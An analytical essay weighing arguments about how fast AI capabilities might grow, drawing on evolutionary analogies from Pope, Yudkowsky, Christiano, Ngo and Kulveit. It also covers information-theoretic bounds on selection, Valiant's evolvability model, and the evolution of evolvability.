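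The calculation assumes that one brain update is worth as much as one generation of natural selection. We can make this explicit by writing the speed advantage as

N × f × q

where N is the number of brain updates in a generation, f is the fraction that culture keeps, and q is the value of one brain update relative to one generation of selection. Pope in effect sets q to 1, and thinks this conservative because brains probably learn more efficiently than evolution. But if q were 1/126,000, the advantage would disappear. Half a second of experience slightly adjusts one person's brain, whereas a generation of selection can shift the frequencies of many genes across a whole population. There is no agreed unit in which to compare the two.

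The number of updates also depends partly on how one chooses to count them. Counting ten updates a second instead of two would make culture look five times faster without any change in people. Much of each generation's learning also repeats that of the last, since every child has to learn to walk and talk. One could lower f to allow for this, but nobody has measured how much to lower it. Pope is probably right that culture outran genes, since technology has clearly changed faster than human anatomy in recent millennia, but the figure of 100,000 adds little to that evidence.

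Pope argues that AI development has little similar wasted learning to recover. To waste as much, a laboratory would have to train each system for billions of steps, delete it, make one small change to the design and start again. Real laboratories put most of their computing power into a few large training runs. They start new models from scratch, but each leading model uses much more computing power than the last. If each used ten times as much, all the earlier ones together would have used 0.1 + 0.01 + 0.001 + …, or about 11%, of what the newest one uses. Recovering all that earlier work would therefore help only a little. Pope also points to MAML, the meta-learning method of Finn and colleagues, which used 10 to 40 times more computation on its inner loop than on its outer loop. Later researchers got similar performance after removing almost all of the inner loop.

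*A lens on the sharp left turn* describes the missing reserve as slack and compares current training to one continuous lifetime. Pope concludes that if we understand what caused the human leap, and AI development lacks that cause, we should not use evolution to forecast how fast AI will develop.

Even so, Pope does not rule out fast progress. It might speed up sharply around the time AI systems contribute more to AI research than people do. AI systems might also seek out training data that gives them useful new abilities, for instance by running many rapid cycles of biological experiments. He expects either route to be less abrupt than the human leap, because neither would suddenly release a learning process many orders of magnitude faster than the one before.

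In his account of the human case, a bottleneck disappeared. That would raise the rate of progress once, but the rate would need some further cause to keep rising. The human leap could therefore have been enormous without implying that progress continues to accelerate.

### Blind search as a lower bound

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) uses the weaknesses of evolution to argue that AI could improve very quickly. He starts from the statistician I. J. Good's 1965 proposal that a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a still better one, and so on.

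Whether this process takes off depends on how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. Yudkowsky calls this quantity k, after the number that determines whether a nuclear chain reaction dies out or grows. If each gain makes possible another gain half as large, k is 0.5, and the gains add up to 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, which never exceeds 2. If k is 1.1, each gain is 10% larger than the one before, and the total has no limit. If k stays constant above 1 and every cycle takes the same time, the proportional rate of improvement settles at a steady value. For that rate to keep rising, k would have to rise or the cycles would have to get shorter.

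Yudkowsky's evidence that k could be high comes from human ancestry. Natural selection has no foresight, so every step towards a complex organ has to be useful when it occurs, or at least not very harmful. If gene B helps only animals that also carry gene A, selection cannot do much for B until A is common. Even a helpful mutation usually disappears by chance. One that raises fitness by a fraction s has a probability of about 2s of spreading through the whole population. In a population of size N, it takes about

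2 ln(N) / s

generations to do so. With a 3% advantage among 500,000 individuals, the probability is 6% and the time is about 875 generations.

This slow process nevertheless led from *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans with a much smaller brain, to modern people. By Yudkowsky's rough dating, *Homo erectus* came 3.2 million years after *Australopithecus*, and *Homo sapiens* came 1.8 million years after that. He sees no sign in the skulls, tools and traces of fire that each improvement took far longer than the last.

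Yudkowsky also argues from brain size. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation allowed it to do the same work with 19%. If extra thinking brought little benefit, selection should have favoured a smaller brain, leaving more energy for other uses. Brains grew instead, so he infers that better designs had made additional brain tissue more valuable. Economists know a similar effect: when lighting becomes cheaper, people may buy so much more of it that they spend more in total.

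Yudkowsky argues that if blind search could achieve this, a designer that can plan ahead should do better. Engineers can imagine a finished machine and work backwards to its parts, which is how they arrived at the wheel. Freely rotating wheels are very rare in living things because a half-formed wheel is seldom useful. He therefore expects engineers to improve intelligence more easily than evolution did, although evolution had a long head start.

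The argument goes further when the designer is itself the thing being improved. Selection acted on ancestral brains from outside, and smarter ancestors did not make natural selection any cleverer. Smarter AI systems could do better AI research. Suppose ability depends on the total design effort so far, P, as P^a. Under evolution P grew at a steady rate. In a self-improving system, ability would itself supply the effort, so P would grow at the rate P^a and ability would grow at the proportional rate

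a × P^(a−1)

If a is 1, this rate is constant and growth is exponential. If a is above 1, the rate rises and progress accelerates. If a is below 1, the rate falls.

Yudkowsky describes the growth of ancestral intelligence over time as linear or somewhat faster than linear, which leaves open whether a self-improving system would accelerate in the sense used here. He also accepts that selection for intelligence probably grew stronger as human ancestors relied more on their brains. If so, more of the total selection happened later, and a record that curves upwards over time is compatible with a = 1. The fossils then suggest that returns did not diminish sharply, without establishing that they increased.

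The size of foresight's advantage is also open to question. *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* accepts that artificial minds could have designs that evolution could not reach, but questions whether intelligence outperforms evolution by enough to make an explosion probable. It points out that evolution produced altruism, which benefits groups in ways that an individual would find hard to foresee.

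There is also a selection bias. Observers exist only on planets where intelligence evolved, so its evolution on Earth does not show that it was likely. Yudkowsky responds that if the path to intelligence contains several extremely improbable steps, they should be spread fairly evenly over the history of the few planets that complete them in time. The interval from *Australopithecus* to humans is too short to contain one of these steps. The bias could therefore hide an extremely improbable step before the first mammals, but probably not one between apes and humans.

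### Copying and editing software

Software has two advantages over brains that don't depend on the fossil record. The first is that it can be edited. People invented farming, science and computers without being able to enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or change the brain's basic methods of learning. Yudkowsky compares the brain to a mass of undocumented code running on tiny filaments that surgeons can barely reach. An AI system could in principle use its gains to add computing power, run faster or improve its algorithms. A neural network's surrounding code is easier to edit than its parameters, because researchers still understand only a small part of what a large network's parameters do.

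The second is that a trained system can be copied with its knowledge intact. A scientist spends many years in school relearning what others already know, and much of that knowledge is lost when the scientist dies. In the lifetime mapping, copying removes the loss that Pope considers the main obstacle to progress in animals.

It is less clear that better copying would produce a second leap. Yudkowsky gives arguments on both sides. Going from no shared knowledge to a little might matter far more than going from a little to nearly perfect sharing, in which case humans have already had most of the benefit. On the other hand, enormous gains followed the printing press, although people had already been speaking and writing for thousands of years. That suggests better transmission can still help a lot after people have begun sharing knowledge.

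### Changing selection pressures

Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, offered an influential explanation of the human leap that does not require a sudden jump in what evolution could achieve (quoted at length in Ngo 2020, *Continuing the takeoffs debate*). Chimpanzees were never under much selection for making technology, doing science or accumulating culture, so some simple changes might have made them much better at all three. Selection also acts mostly on individuals, who may gain little from passing on knowledge even when their group gains a lot. When circumstances changed and these abilities became advantageous, they improved quickly.

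AI developers, in contrast, try to make their systems useful at every stage, so Christiano expects usefulness to rise fairly smoothly. An AI system of intermediate ability should already be doing valuable work, whereas a chimpanzee is little use as a research assistant because it was never selected for research. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* traces his case for gradual progress to a 2018 essay and reports that he still put the chance of a fast takeoff, a very abrupt rise in AI abilities, at about one in three.

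Yudkowsky and Christiano agree that the target of selection on human ancestors probably changed. Christiano thinks this explains why the leap looked so sudden, while Yudkowsky maintains that selection still kept producing improvements once it favoured intelligence. Both could be right about the past, because the change of target can explain when the leap happened and the ease of improvement can explain its size.

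Ngo examines the two premises behind Christiano's argument. The first is that simple changes would have made chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture. Ngo gives this a probability of about 50%, but stresses that the number is very rough. Alternatively, culture may be of little use until a species can copy skills accurately. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p, the skill lasts for an average of 1/(1 − p) generations, counting the one in which it first appears. That is 10 generations at 90% accuracy, 20 at 95%, and 100 at 99%. A steady improvement in memory or attention could then make culture abruptly more valuable, with no change in what selection favours.

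The second premise is that people will keep pursuing every simple but powerful change to their AI systems. Ngo puts the probability of this at about 30%. Whole fields can overlook something important, as when researchers largely dismissed neural networks for years after an influential critique by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert. Developers may also be unable to specify what they want. If they train systems on whatever is easiest to measure and hope that broader abilities follow, some of those abilities could appear as suddenly as they did in human evolution. If the two premises were independent, Ngo's figures would give a 15% chance that both hold.

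### Channels that animals already had

Pope's argument depends on animals losing nearly everything they learn. Kulveit (2023), in *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, disputes this. Young animals imitate their parents, and some parents teach. Offspring can also inherit beneficial microbes, chemical marks that affect how genes work, and the effects of conditions in the womb or egg, and beavers leave dams behind. Because so many species have evolved ways around the genetic bottleneck, Kulveit doubts that a huge benefit was available to the first species to find one.

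Kulveit gives particular weight to mirror neurons, which fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it sees another perform it. About 10% of the neurons in two regions of the monkey brain do this. He takes this as evidence that monkeys could already copy a good deal of behaviour. This inference is uncertain, since a neuron that responds to a familiar action need not help an animal learn a new one.

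A reader of Kulveit's article replied that none of these channels can carry much general knowledge of the world without symbolic language. A beaver inherits a dam but no explanation of how dams work. On this view, knowledge accumulates only if a population gains it faster than it loses it through deaths. Other species could have many weak channels and still fall below that threshold, with only humans above it. The main part of Pope's account would then still hold, though the literal claim that animals lose everything would be false.

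Kulveit suggests that culture itself was the new element. Ideas and practices can spread from brain to brain, and those that spread best become common. Once each idea led to more than one copy on average, a second process of variation and selection began, much faster than the genetic one. It led to the use of fire, symbolic communication and the division of labour. On this account, the leap came from the start of a new kind of search, and the capacity to transmit information may have existed long before.

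It is hard to tell these explanations apart by looking at people today, because thousands of generations of living with culture have changed human biology. Our unusual talent for learning from others could be a result of culture as much as its cause. Kulveit compares this to dogs. Chihuahuas are more docile than wolves, but nobody concludes from this that their ancestors were domesticated because they were already that docile.

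The dates are also awkward for any explanation that relies on one sudden change. Another reader of the article listed them in the discussion beneath it:

| Development | Approximate time before present |
|---|---|
| Stone tools | 2.5 million years |
| Fires made by human ancestors | 1.5 million years |
| *Homo sapiens* | 300,000 years |
| *Homo sapiens* spreads out of Africa | 55,000 years |
| Farming and the first cities | 12,000 years |
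| Writing | 6,000 years |

If better transmission of knowledge arrived with *Homo sapiens*, almost 290,000 years passed before farming began. The same reader thinks farming is a better candidate for the leap, partly because it began independently in several parts of the world.

A slow build-up could also produce this pattern. A third participant in the discussion suggests that technology advanced in proportion to population, while population grew with technology. If a population of 1 million improves its technology by 0.1% a century, one of 10 million would improve it by 1% a century. Each advance then raises the proportional rate of the next, which is acceleration in the strict sense. Progress would look almost flat for a very long time and then rise steeply, without any late change in brains or in the ability to pass on knowledge. Pope's single bottleneck does not explain this continuing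 rise, so the human case may involve both a threshold and a feedback loop.

### How much one case can tell us

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, objected to Pope's conclusion on more general grounds. People often learn from a reference class, a set of past cases similar to the one in question, even when some of the mechanisms differ. Mowshowitz argued that if human abilities had grown smoothly over millions of years, nearly everyone would take that as a reason to expect smooth progress in AI. The leap that did occur should therefore be some evidence against smooth progress.

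Pope replied that the human leap is evidence that learning systems in general tend to leap only if it was more likely with such a tendency than without one. He thinks culture made the leap almost certain either way, so it is not evidence for a general tendency. He considers Mowshowitz's smooth alternative nearly impossible.

This reply is valid if Pope's explanation is right, but its strength depends on how confident we are in that explanation. Suppose the leap was certain if there is a general tendency. If there is no such tendency, suppose the leap was still certain if Pope is right about culture, but had a 10% chance if he is wrong. Someone 80% confident in Pope's explanation would put the chance of a leap without a general tendency at 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.82. Seeing the leap would then raise their probability of a general tendency from 50% to about 55%. For someone only 20% confident,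 the chance of a leap without a general tendency would be 0.28, and the probability would rise from 50% to about 78%. Kulveit's doubts about the history therefore strengthen Mowshowitz's objection, although he does not claim to know the correct explanation.

Mowshowitz also found Pope's two remaining routes to fast progress very similar to culture. People improve how they train other people, and they prepare better material for the young to learn from. AI systems that do AI research or collect their own training data would do much the same for their successors. Pope accepted a moderate similarity for training data but little for AI research, since humans have not been able to redesign their own brains. Yudkowsky cites this same difference as a reason to expect faster progress, and it does not make AI research a slower route.

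### Premises that newer systems have altered

Several of these arguments predate the agent-evolving systems of 2025 and 2026. In these systems, a language model proposes changes to its agent harness. The system tests each new version on a set of tasks and keeps promising ones as starting points for more changes.

Byrnes's premise that automated search only adjusts settings inside a human design is now weaker, because these searches can rewrite program code, including the parts that determine how an agent plans, checks its work and uses its memory. But people still chose the training method behind the language model, and usually the tests used to select versions. The argument about how much computation a search needs has also changed, because testing a new harness takes far less than training a new model from scratch.

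Pope's description of AI development holds up better in one respect, because a new version inherits its parent's improved code and little is lost between generations. But the first of his routes to fast progress, AI systems contributing to AI research, was once only a possibility and is now happening. Experiments are needed to determine how far inherited improvements carry over to new tasks and whether they compound.

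Yudkowsky's thought experiment of a system that edits itself has become a working method. His 2013 paper lists a "soup of self-modifying systems governed by a fitness evaluator" among the ways an intelligence explosion might begin. The newer systems combine the two processes he contrasted. A language model can use foresight when it proposes a change, but the outer loop still keeps or discards versions according to their scores.

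### Where the positions part

Much of the disagreement is about whether AI development wastes a large amount of learning. Pope thinks it does not, because most of the computation in training goes into a model that is kept. Kulveit points to what is lost between conversations. In 2023, if a user explained something new to GPT-4, the model did not retain it in the next conversation. This loss resembles the one Pope describes in animals, and a system that kept useful lessons from all its conversations might gain a great deal. How much it would gain depends on how many of those lessons are new, since many users explain the same things.

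Retained knowledge helps only if the system can tell good ideas from bad ones. Byrnes (2025), in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, argues that progress needs three things, namely the generation and transmission of ideas, selection among them, and open-ended accumulation of new ideas on top of the old. He thinks Pope explains only transmission. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, could keep improving because the rules determined who had won. A proof checker can provide a similar check in mathematics. Business strategy and moral philosophy have no such check, so people rely on their own sense of whether an idea fits with everything else they know. Byrnes wrote in early 2025 that public AI models did not yet combine all three to any significant degree. Agent-evolving systems supply some selection and accumulation, at least on tasks with a reliable score.

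Christiano's forecast depends more on the people involved. If developers notice and use each simple improvement soon after it becomes possible, no large backlog can build up, and progress should be fairly smooth. If they overlook one for years while computing power grows, discovering it could have a much larger effect than it would have had earlier. Ngo makes this point about cases where insights and computing power multiply each other's value.

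Yudkowsky's forecast depends on whether improvements stay easy enough to find as systems become more capable. It doesn't require a backlog or a repeat of the human cultural transition. Even if Pope is right that nothing in AI development corresponds to the learning that animals lose at death, progress could still accelerate if each generation of AI systems made the next one sufficiently easier to improve. If each improvement instead became much harder to find than the last, progress would slow even with perfect copying and unlimited freedom to edit.

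## How long a cycle takes and how much it can learn

Both sides in the forecasting dispute describe genetic evolution as slow, but "slow" can mean that each outer step takes a lot of calendar time, that it contains many inner steps, or that it yields little information about what the system should become. Pope's count of brain updates per human generation concerns the number of inner steps, while the observation that brains took millions of years to evolve concerns calendar time.

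The table gives rough figures for the first two.

| System | Outer step | Calendar time | Inner steps per outer step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory bacteria | One transition to a new target trait | Nine days | About 60 generations |
| Mammals | One generation | Months in mice, 20 to 30 years in humans | About a billion brain updates in humans, on Pope's count |
| MAML | One change to the starting parameters | About a second for a small network | One or a few training steps per task |
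| Agent-evolving systems | One new version of the harness | A few hours | One attempt at each test task |

The bacterial row follows the lineage mapping, in which a generation is an inner step, and the mammalian row follows the lifetime mapping, in which a generation is an outer step. The nine days come from an experiment that put bacterial lineages through 80 transitions in 720 days. The 60 generations are based on an assumed hundredfold dilution of the culture each day, after which the bacteria must double about 6.6 times to recover. Runs of self-modifying agents typically last 80 to 100 iterations, and an 80-iteration run that took two weeks would average about four hours per iteration.

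### Keeping one candidate in k

The third quantity has a simple upper limit when an outer loop works by trial and selection. If the loop generates k candidates, tests them and keeps only the best, it retains only which candidate won. A choice among k possibilities carries at most log₂ k bits.

A slightly more careful argument gives the same answer. Let p(x) be the probability that the generator produces design x on any one try. The loop can keep x only if x is among the k candidates, which has probability at most k × p(x). Selection therefore multiplies the probability of any design by at most k. The information gained is the average logarithm of that multiplier, so it cannot exceed log₂ k.

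Yudkowsky's *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* applies this reasoning to a species in which two parents have 16 children and two survive. Selection keeps one child in eight, so it supplies at most 3 bits per generation. Keeping one in 1,000 would supply at most 10 bits, and one in a million about 20.

Doubling the number of candidates adds only one bit, so large batches use tests inefficiently. A thousand tests in a single round yield at most 10 bits, while the same number spread over 500 rounds of two yields up to 500 bits. However, the second plan needs 500 cycles, which is practical for a program that finishes a cycle in seconds but not for an elephant breeder.

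The bound holds only if the loop uses no information about the losers, including their scores. If it recorded the full ranking of 16 candidates, it could learn up to log₂(16!), or about 44 bits, instead of 4. The bound also excludes any knowledge already built into the generator, and it applies to a single choice, whereas a population makes many at once. Noisy tests will keep a real system well below the bound. Bits also measure how specific a result is, not its value.

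### Information gained per generation

Kimura (1961), in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, made an early estimate of how fast evolution as a whole accumulates genetic information. He measured this information by how improbable it would be for a genome to arise by chance. On this measure, information accumulates in proportion to the substitutional load, the fitness a population loses while a better version of a gene replaces a worse one. Kimura put this load at 0.199 per generation on a natural logarithmic scale, or about 0.29 bits (0.199 / ln 2). He estimated that animals had gained about 100 million bits in the 500 million years since the start of the Cambrian period, an average of 0.2 bits a year. That total is less than 2% of what a genome the size of ours could hold.

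Recombination, the shuffling of genes from two parents, can make a population gain information much faster. In *Why have sex?*, a chapter of his 2003 textbook, David MacKay calculated that the rate for a sexual population could be on the order of the square root of its genome size. *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution* gives the same rule for random mating and perfect selection.

A simplified example shows where the square root comes from. Suppose each animal has 10,000 genes, each gene starts with a 50% chance of being a good version, and fitness is the number of good versions. That number will vary by chance between animals, with a standard deviation of 50. If only the better half breeds, the average rises by about 0.8 standard deviations, or 40 genes. Mating then reshuffles the genes and restores the spread, so the next generation can gain another 40. In an asexual population,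 descendants of the best few genomes take over, and further progress requires new mutations.

Forty more good genes amount to about half a bit of information, not 40 bits, because each of the 10,000 genes has become only slightly more likely to be good, at 50.4% instead of 50%. But the information grows with the square of that increase. After ten generations the chance is 54% and the total is about 46 bits, whereas ten one-in-two choices along a single line of descent could supply at most 10 bits.

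Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a general bound that explains how both kinds of result can hold. They compare the range of states a population might reach under selection with the range it would reach without it, and measure the difference in bits. In one generation, this difference can grow by at most

N × C

where N is the population size, or by 2N × C if selection acts on both parents of each offspring. C is the cost of selection, the population average of w log₂ w, with w again standing for relative fitness. If only one individual in k breeds, the breeders have w = k and the others have w = 0, so C is exactly log₂ k. Early theorists had taken this cost itself as the speed limit, but Hledík and colleagues found that the true ceiling is about N times higher.

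A population can come close to that ceiling only if selection on each gene is weak. Guaranteeing that a new mutation takes over a population of 100 would require letting only its first carrier breed. This gains log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, at a cost of 6.6, whereas selection that only improves the mutation's odds can gain up to 100 bits per unit of cost. Much of the cost of strong selection goes toward making a gene spread quickly, which adds no information to the final result.

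For humans, Hledík and colleagues consider an effective population of 10,000 and a cost of 0.03, which gives a bound of 600 bits per generation, about 2,000 times Kimura's figure. At that rate, a million generations would be enough to specify a tenth of the genome. They think this is unlikely to have happened, because some selection was probably strong and changing conditions would have reversed some of the gains. Mammals could therefore gain anywhere from a fraction of a bit to hundreds of bits of information per outer step.

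The formula allows the factor of N for asexual populations too, but they have trouble achieving it. Good mutations in different individuals compete because no descendant can inherit both. Recombination lets a descendant inherit both, although it can also break up combinations of genes that work well only together.

Populations also have to keep what they gain, since mutation keeps eroding it. If μ is the mutation rate per gene, strong selection maintains about ln 2 / μ bits for each unit of cost. Weak selection with recombination maintains about

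N / (μ(1 + 4Nμ))

In one simulation, 40 individuals with 1,000 genes kept 88 bits, less than a tenth of a bit per gene, while using only 0.0012 bits a generation. The formula may also explain a puzzle in Yudkowsky's essay. An addendum reports that simulations with recombination did not match the limit he had described, and that the information a population could support scaled with the inverse square of the mutation rate. When Nμ is large, the formula reduces to 1 / (4μ²), which scales the same way.

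### A direction for every parameter

Gradient-based training gets a different kind of feedback, the gradient, which contains one slope for each parameter. For a network with a million parameters, the standard algorithm computes all million slopes using about as much computation as a few evaluations of the network. MAML's outer loop gets a slope for each of its starting parameters at every step.

A mutation is a step in a direction that doesn't depend on the gradient. In a space of a million dimensions, almost every random direction is nearly at right angles to the gradient, so a small random step that helps typically reduces the loss by only about a thousandth as much as a step of the same length along the gradient. Choosing the best of 1,000 random steps raises this to only about three thousandths.

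A million slopes computed from the same few examples do not provide a million bits of information about the task. The labels on 25 images drawn from five classes carry at most 25 × log₂ 5, or about 58 bits. The gradient's advantage is that it uses the information in the examples to adjust every parameter at once.

A varied population can do some of this as well. Frank places learning methods on a spectrum, from those that calculate slopes at a single point to those that estimate them from differences in performance across a population. Selection on a sexual population works in the second way and can shift thousands of gene frequencies in one generation, as in the example of the 10,000 genes. But it can estimate a slope only where the population already varies, while a calculated gradient also covers parameters that have never changed.

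In the simulations by Kounios and colleagues, the program tested every connection in both directions, so the outer loop learned a direction for each one, much as it would from a gradient. A real lineage would have to get the same information from mutations in living animals. The simulations may therefore greatly overstate how quickly its map would improve, even if the principle is right.

### Valiant's model of evolution as learning

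Counting bits does not show which problems selection can solve. Leslie Valiant, a computer scientist who helped found the mathematical theory of learning, addressed this question in *Evolvability* (2009). He called a class of targets "evolvable" if selection can reliably reach them, whereas biologists use the word to describe a lineage.

In Valiant's model, an organism has to respond to n conditions, each of which is either +1 or −1. For example, a condition could be whether a cell is making a certain protein. An ideal function f gives the best response to each combination of conditions, and the organism's genome encodes some other function r. Its performance is the correlation between the two:

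Perf(r) = Σ f(x) r(x) D(x)

where the sum runs over all combinations x, and D(x) is how often each occurs. A perfect organism scores 1, and one that responds at random scores about 0.

Each generation produces a limited number of mutants and tests each one on a limited number of experiences. If some mutants do clearly better than the parent, one of them replaces it. Otherwise, a mutant that does about as well may replace it. A class of functions is evolvable if this process gets close to any target in the class from any starting point, using numbers of mutants, experiences and generations that grow only polynomially with n, rather than doubling with every added condition.

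Some useful functions pass the test. Suppose the ideal response is to switch a gene on only when conditions 1 and 4 both hold, and that all combinations of conditions are equally common. An organism that responds to condition 2 alone scores 0. A mutation that swaps condition 2 for condition 1 raises the score to 0.5, and another that adds condition 4 raises it to 1. Valiant proved that such rules, called monotone conjunctions, are evolvable under this uniform distribution. With n conditions, mutations that add, remove or swap one condition give only about n² variants to test. But no mechanism in the model can evolve conjunctions under every possible distribution of conditions.

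Parity functions are learnable but not evolvable. In a parity function, the ideal response depends on whether an odd number of the conditions in some hidden subset hold. With 20 conditions, there are about a million possible subsets. If all combinations of conditions are equally likely, a parity rule based on any wrong subset scores exactly 0, even if it is wrong about only one condition, so the scores don't show which wrong subsets are close. Other kinds of rule do not help much, because the squares of a rule's correlations with all million parities add up to 1. A rule can therefore have a correlation of 0.1 or more with at most 100 of them.

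A learner that can inspect individual examples can learn parity easily. Each example gives one equation about which conditions belong to the subset, and a few dozen equations are normally enough to solve for all 20. Selection cannot do this, because an organism's fitness is the total of its successes and failures, with no record of which experience caused which.

Vitaly Feldman showed exactly how restrictive this is by proving that Valiant's model is equivalent to learning from correlational statistical queries, as *Evolution with Drifting Targets* (2010) recounts. Such a learner chooses a function φ and receives only an estimate of the average of φ(x)f(x), which is the correlation between φ and the target f. It never sees an individual example. One direction of the equivalence holds because testing a mutant's performance amounts to making such a query. The other holds because one can design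 mutations that succeed only if a given correlation exceeds some threshold, so that the genome records the answer. The equivalence also holds when the target changes gradually.

Parity is hard for evolution, and it is hard for training with gradients averaged over many examples too, because such a gradient is also a statistical estimate. With a squared error, the only part of the gradient that depends on the target is a correlation of exactly the kind Feldman describes. So for a known distribution of conditions, some evolutionary mechanism in the model can learn whatever such training can learn from estimates of limited precision, though it may need far more trials. Any polynomial increase counts as feasible in the model, but n² is a million when n is 1,000 and a trillion when n is a million.

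*A Complete Characterization of Statistical Query Learning with Applications to Evolvability* (Feldman, 2010) also describes a large class of evolutionary algorithms unlike the few known before, and presents them as evidence that evolution in the model is more versatile than earlier results suggested. Organisms may not use anything like these algorithms. Feldman's constructions let any efficient computer program generate mutations, whereas real mutations arise from copying errors and chemical damage. The basic model also has no recombination and gives each function a single ideal target.

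The most realistic feature of Valiant's model is probably its restriction to aggregate feedback. *Attribute-Efficient Evolvability of Linear Functions* also treats this as what makes Darwinian selection restrictive. The model has rarely been tested. *Simulating Evolvability as a Learning Algorithm* (2025) reported finding no earlier empirical study of general conjunctions or majority functions under Valiant's rules, and used simulations to begin studying them. For now, the model is better evidence about what selection cannot do than about how fast any real species evolves.

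### Outer loops over code and architecture

Many machine learning systems have no gradient in their outer loop either. Nobody can differentiate a test score with respect to whether a program contains a function or a network has an extra connection. The outer loop has to try the change and measure the score, as selection does. An agent-evolving system that keeps one of every ten new harnesses, and uses nothing else from the tests, gains at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, from each choice.

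*Provably Sub-Linear Two-Timescale NeuroEvolution with Online Plasticity* (Lin and Chen, 2026) gives an example in which only the outer loop works this way. NEAT, the older method it builds on, mutates both a network's wiring and its connection strengths, then scores the result. When many strengths change at random, the score gives weak guidance about which changes helped. Lin and Chen left the wiring to evolution and let the network adjust its connection strengths during each trial, using a rule that depends on local activity and reward. On four standard control tasks, with the same amount of interaction, their method reached higher final scores than NEAT and varied less between runs.

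They also proved, for a simplified version, that the average shortfall from the best fixed network in the pool shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T over T outer rounds. Halving this upper bound takes four times as many rounds. The proof assumes a finite pool of designs and a score for every design in every round, which is much more feedback than learning only which one won.

Using a language model to propose the edits changes the comparison again, because the model can read the current code and the record of a failed task, then suggest a change aimed at that failure. Suppose one in a million random edits would fix a fault, but one in ten of the model's proposals would. Finding a fix by random search takes about 20 bits of selection. The model's proposals are 100,000 times more likely to work, so the model supplies log₂ 100,000, or 16.6, of those bits before any test is run, and selection has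 to supply only the remaining 3.3. This is consistent with the log₂ k bound, which limits only the information that comes from selection.

Biological variation also favours some outcomes over others. If a single letter changes in ATG, the DNA code for the amino acid methionine, three of the nine possible changes produce isoleucine and only one produces valine. Developmental bias likewise makes some traits more likely to arise than others, and past selection may have made such biases useful. But isoleucine is the more likely result whether or not the organism needs it. A language model's proposals can depend on what has just gone wrong, which makes them directed in a way that ordinary mutations are not. They can also be wrong in a consistent direction, and a model that never proposes an unusual but necessary edit may do worse than random search.

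Researchers could measure the size of this advantage by running the same outer loop with the same starting agent, tests and computing budget, and changing only the source of the edits. One version would use random edits that still produce working code. A second would use a language model given the code but no record of failures, and a third would add the real record. A fourth would substitute records of unrelated failures, to test whether the content of the feedback matters or only the extra text.

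The comparison would measure the probability that an edit improves performance on tasks kept out of the search, the size of the improvement, and the computing time per edit. If the probability is 1% with random edits and 8% with the full record, using the record to direct edits contributes log₂ 8, or 3 bits, per successful edit. Repeating the comparison on later versions of the agent would show whether this advantage disappears once the model has fixed the faults it can recognise.

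## Whether natural selection can favour evolvability

A lineage's genotype-phenotype map can make useful mutations more likely, but it is hard to explain how natural selection could favour such a map. Selection depends on how many offspring organisms leave now, while the benefits of evolvability often go to distant descendants.

The biologist Andreas Wagner (2022) distinguishes first-order from second-order selection. First-order selection acts on a mutation through its own effect on survival and reproduction. Second-order selection, which is weaker, acts on a mutation through its influence on later mutations.

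Biologists have three main explanations for how evolvability could increase. One is lineage selection, in which lines of descent survive or die out according to how well they adapt. Another is hitchhiking, in which a gene that increases the supply of mutations spreads together with a good mutation it has produced. Evolvability may also be a by-product, as in the simulations by Kounios and colleagues, where selection kept each regulatory connection for its immediate effect. *Is evolvability evolvable?* (Pigliucci, 2008) presents the dispute as one between natural selection and by-product, though both can occur in the same evolutionary history.

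### The sceptics' argument

Suppose a mutation has no effect today but makes later mutations more useful. Until those later mutations arrive, only chance determines whether it spreads. A new neutral mutation in a population of N asexual individuals has a probability of 1/N of taking over. If the mutation instead lowers fitness by 1%, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers falls by about 1% a generation. After 500 generations, the ratio is less than 1% of its original value, so a change in the environment at that point comes too late to help.

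*Experimental evolution of evolvability* (Barnett, Meister and Rainey, 2025) traces this argument to several sceptics, including Sniegowski and Murphy (2006) and Michael Lynch in *The frailty of adaptive hypotheses for the origins of organismal complexity* (2007). The sceptics also doubt that lineage selection can compensate. Individuals are born and die far more often than lineages do, so selection among individuals has many more opportunities to act. Lineage selection also needs lineages that stay distinct, differ in evolvability and replace one another. If those conditions are rare, it might occasionally remove a lineage that adapts badly, but it could not refine a complex trait over many steps.

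Hitchhiking also has problems. Partridge and Barton (2000), in *Natural Selection*, point out that most new mutations are harmful, so a gene that causes more of them usually harms its carriers. In sexual species, recombination also separates the gene from the good mutations it causes. If the two are on different chromosomes, an offspring that inherits the good mutation has only a 50% chance of also inheriting the gene. After ten generations, only about one in 1,000 copies of the good mutation would still be with the gene that caused it.

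Partridge and Barton applied these doubts to a case in yeast. The protein Sup35 helps end the production of other proteins at the right place. It sometimes switches to a self-propagating form, called a prion, which lets production run on and so gives some proteins an extra segment. True and Lindquist had found that the prion changed growth in nearly half of 150 tests across different strains and environments, sometimes for the better. They suggested that selection maintains the parts of Sup35 that allow the switch because the resulting variety occasionally helps yeast survive bad conditions. But deleting those parts also affected growth, so they may have another function. Partridge and Barton thought it simpler to regard the extra variety as a side effect of disrupted gene expression. They concluded that decades of research had produced little direct evidence of genetic systems evolving to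 facilitate evolution, although they thought sexual recombination was probably one such case.

### Mutation rates in asexual populations

Asexual bacteria avoid the problem of recombination, because a gene that raises the mutation rate stays in the same genome as the mutations it causes. In the longest-running test, 12 populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* have evolved from one ancestor for more than 73,000 generations. According to *Divergent Evolution of Mutation Rates and Biases in the Long-Term Evolution Experiment*, some of them acquired defects in DNA repair that greatly increased their mutation rates, but biologists still debate whether selection tunes mutation rates adaptively.

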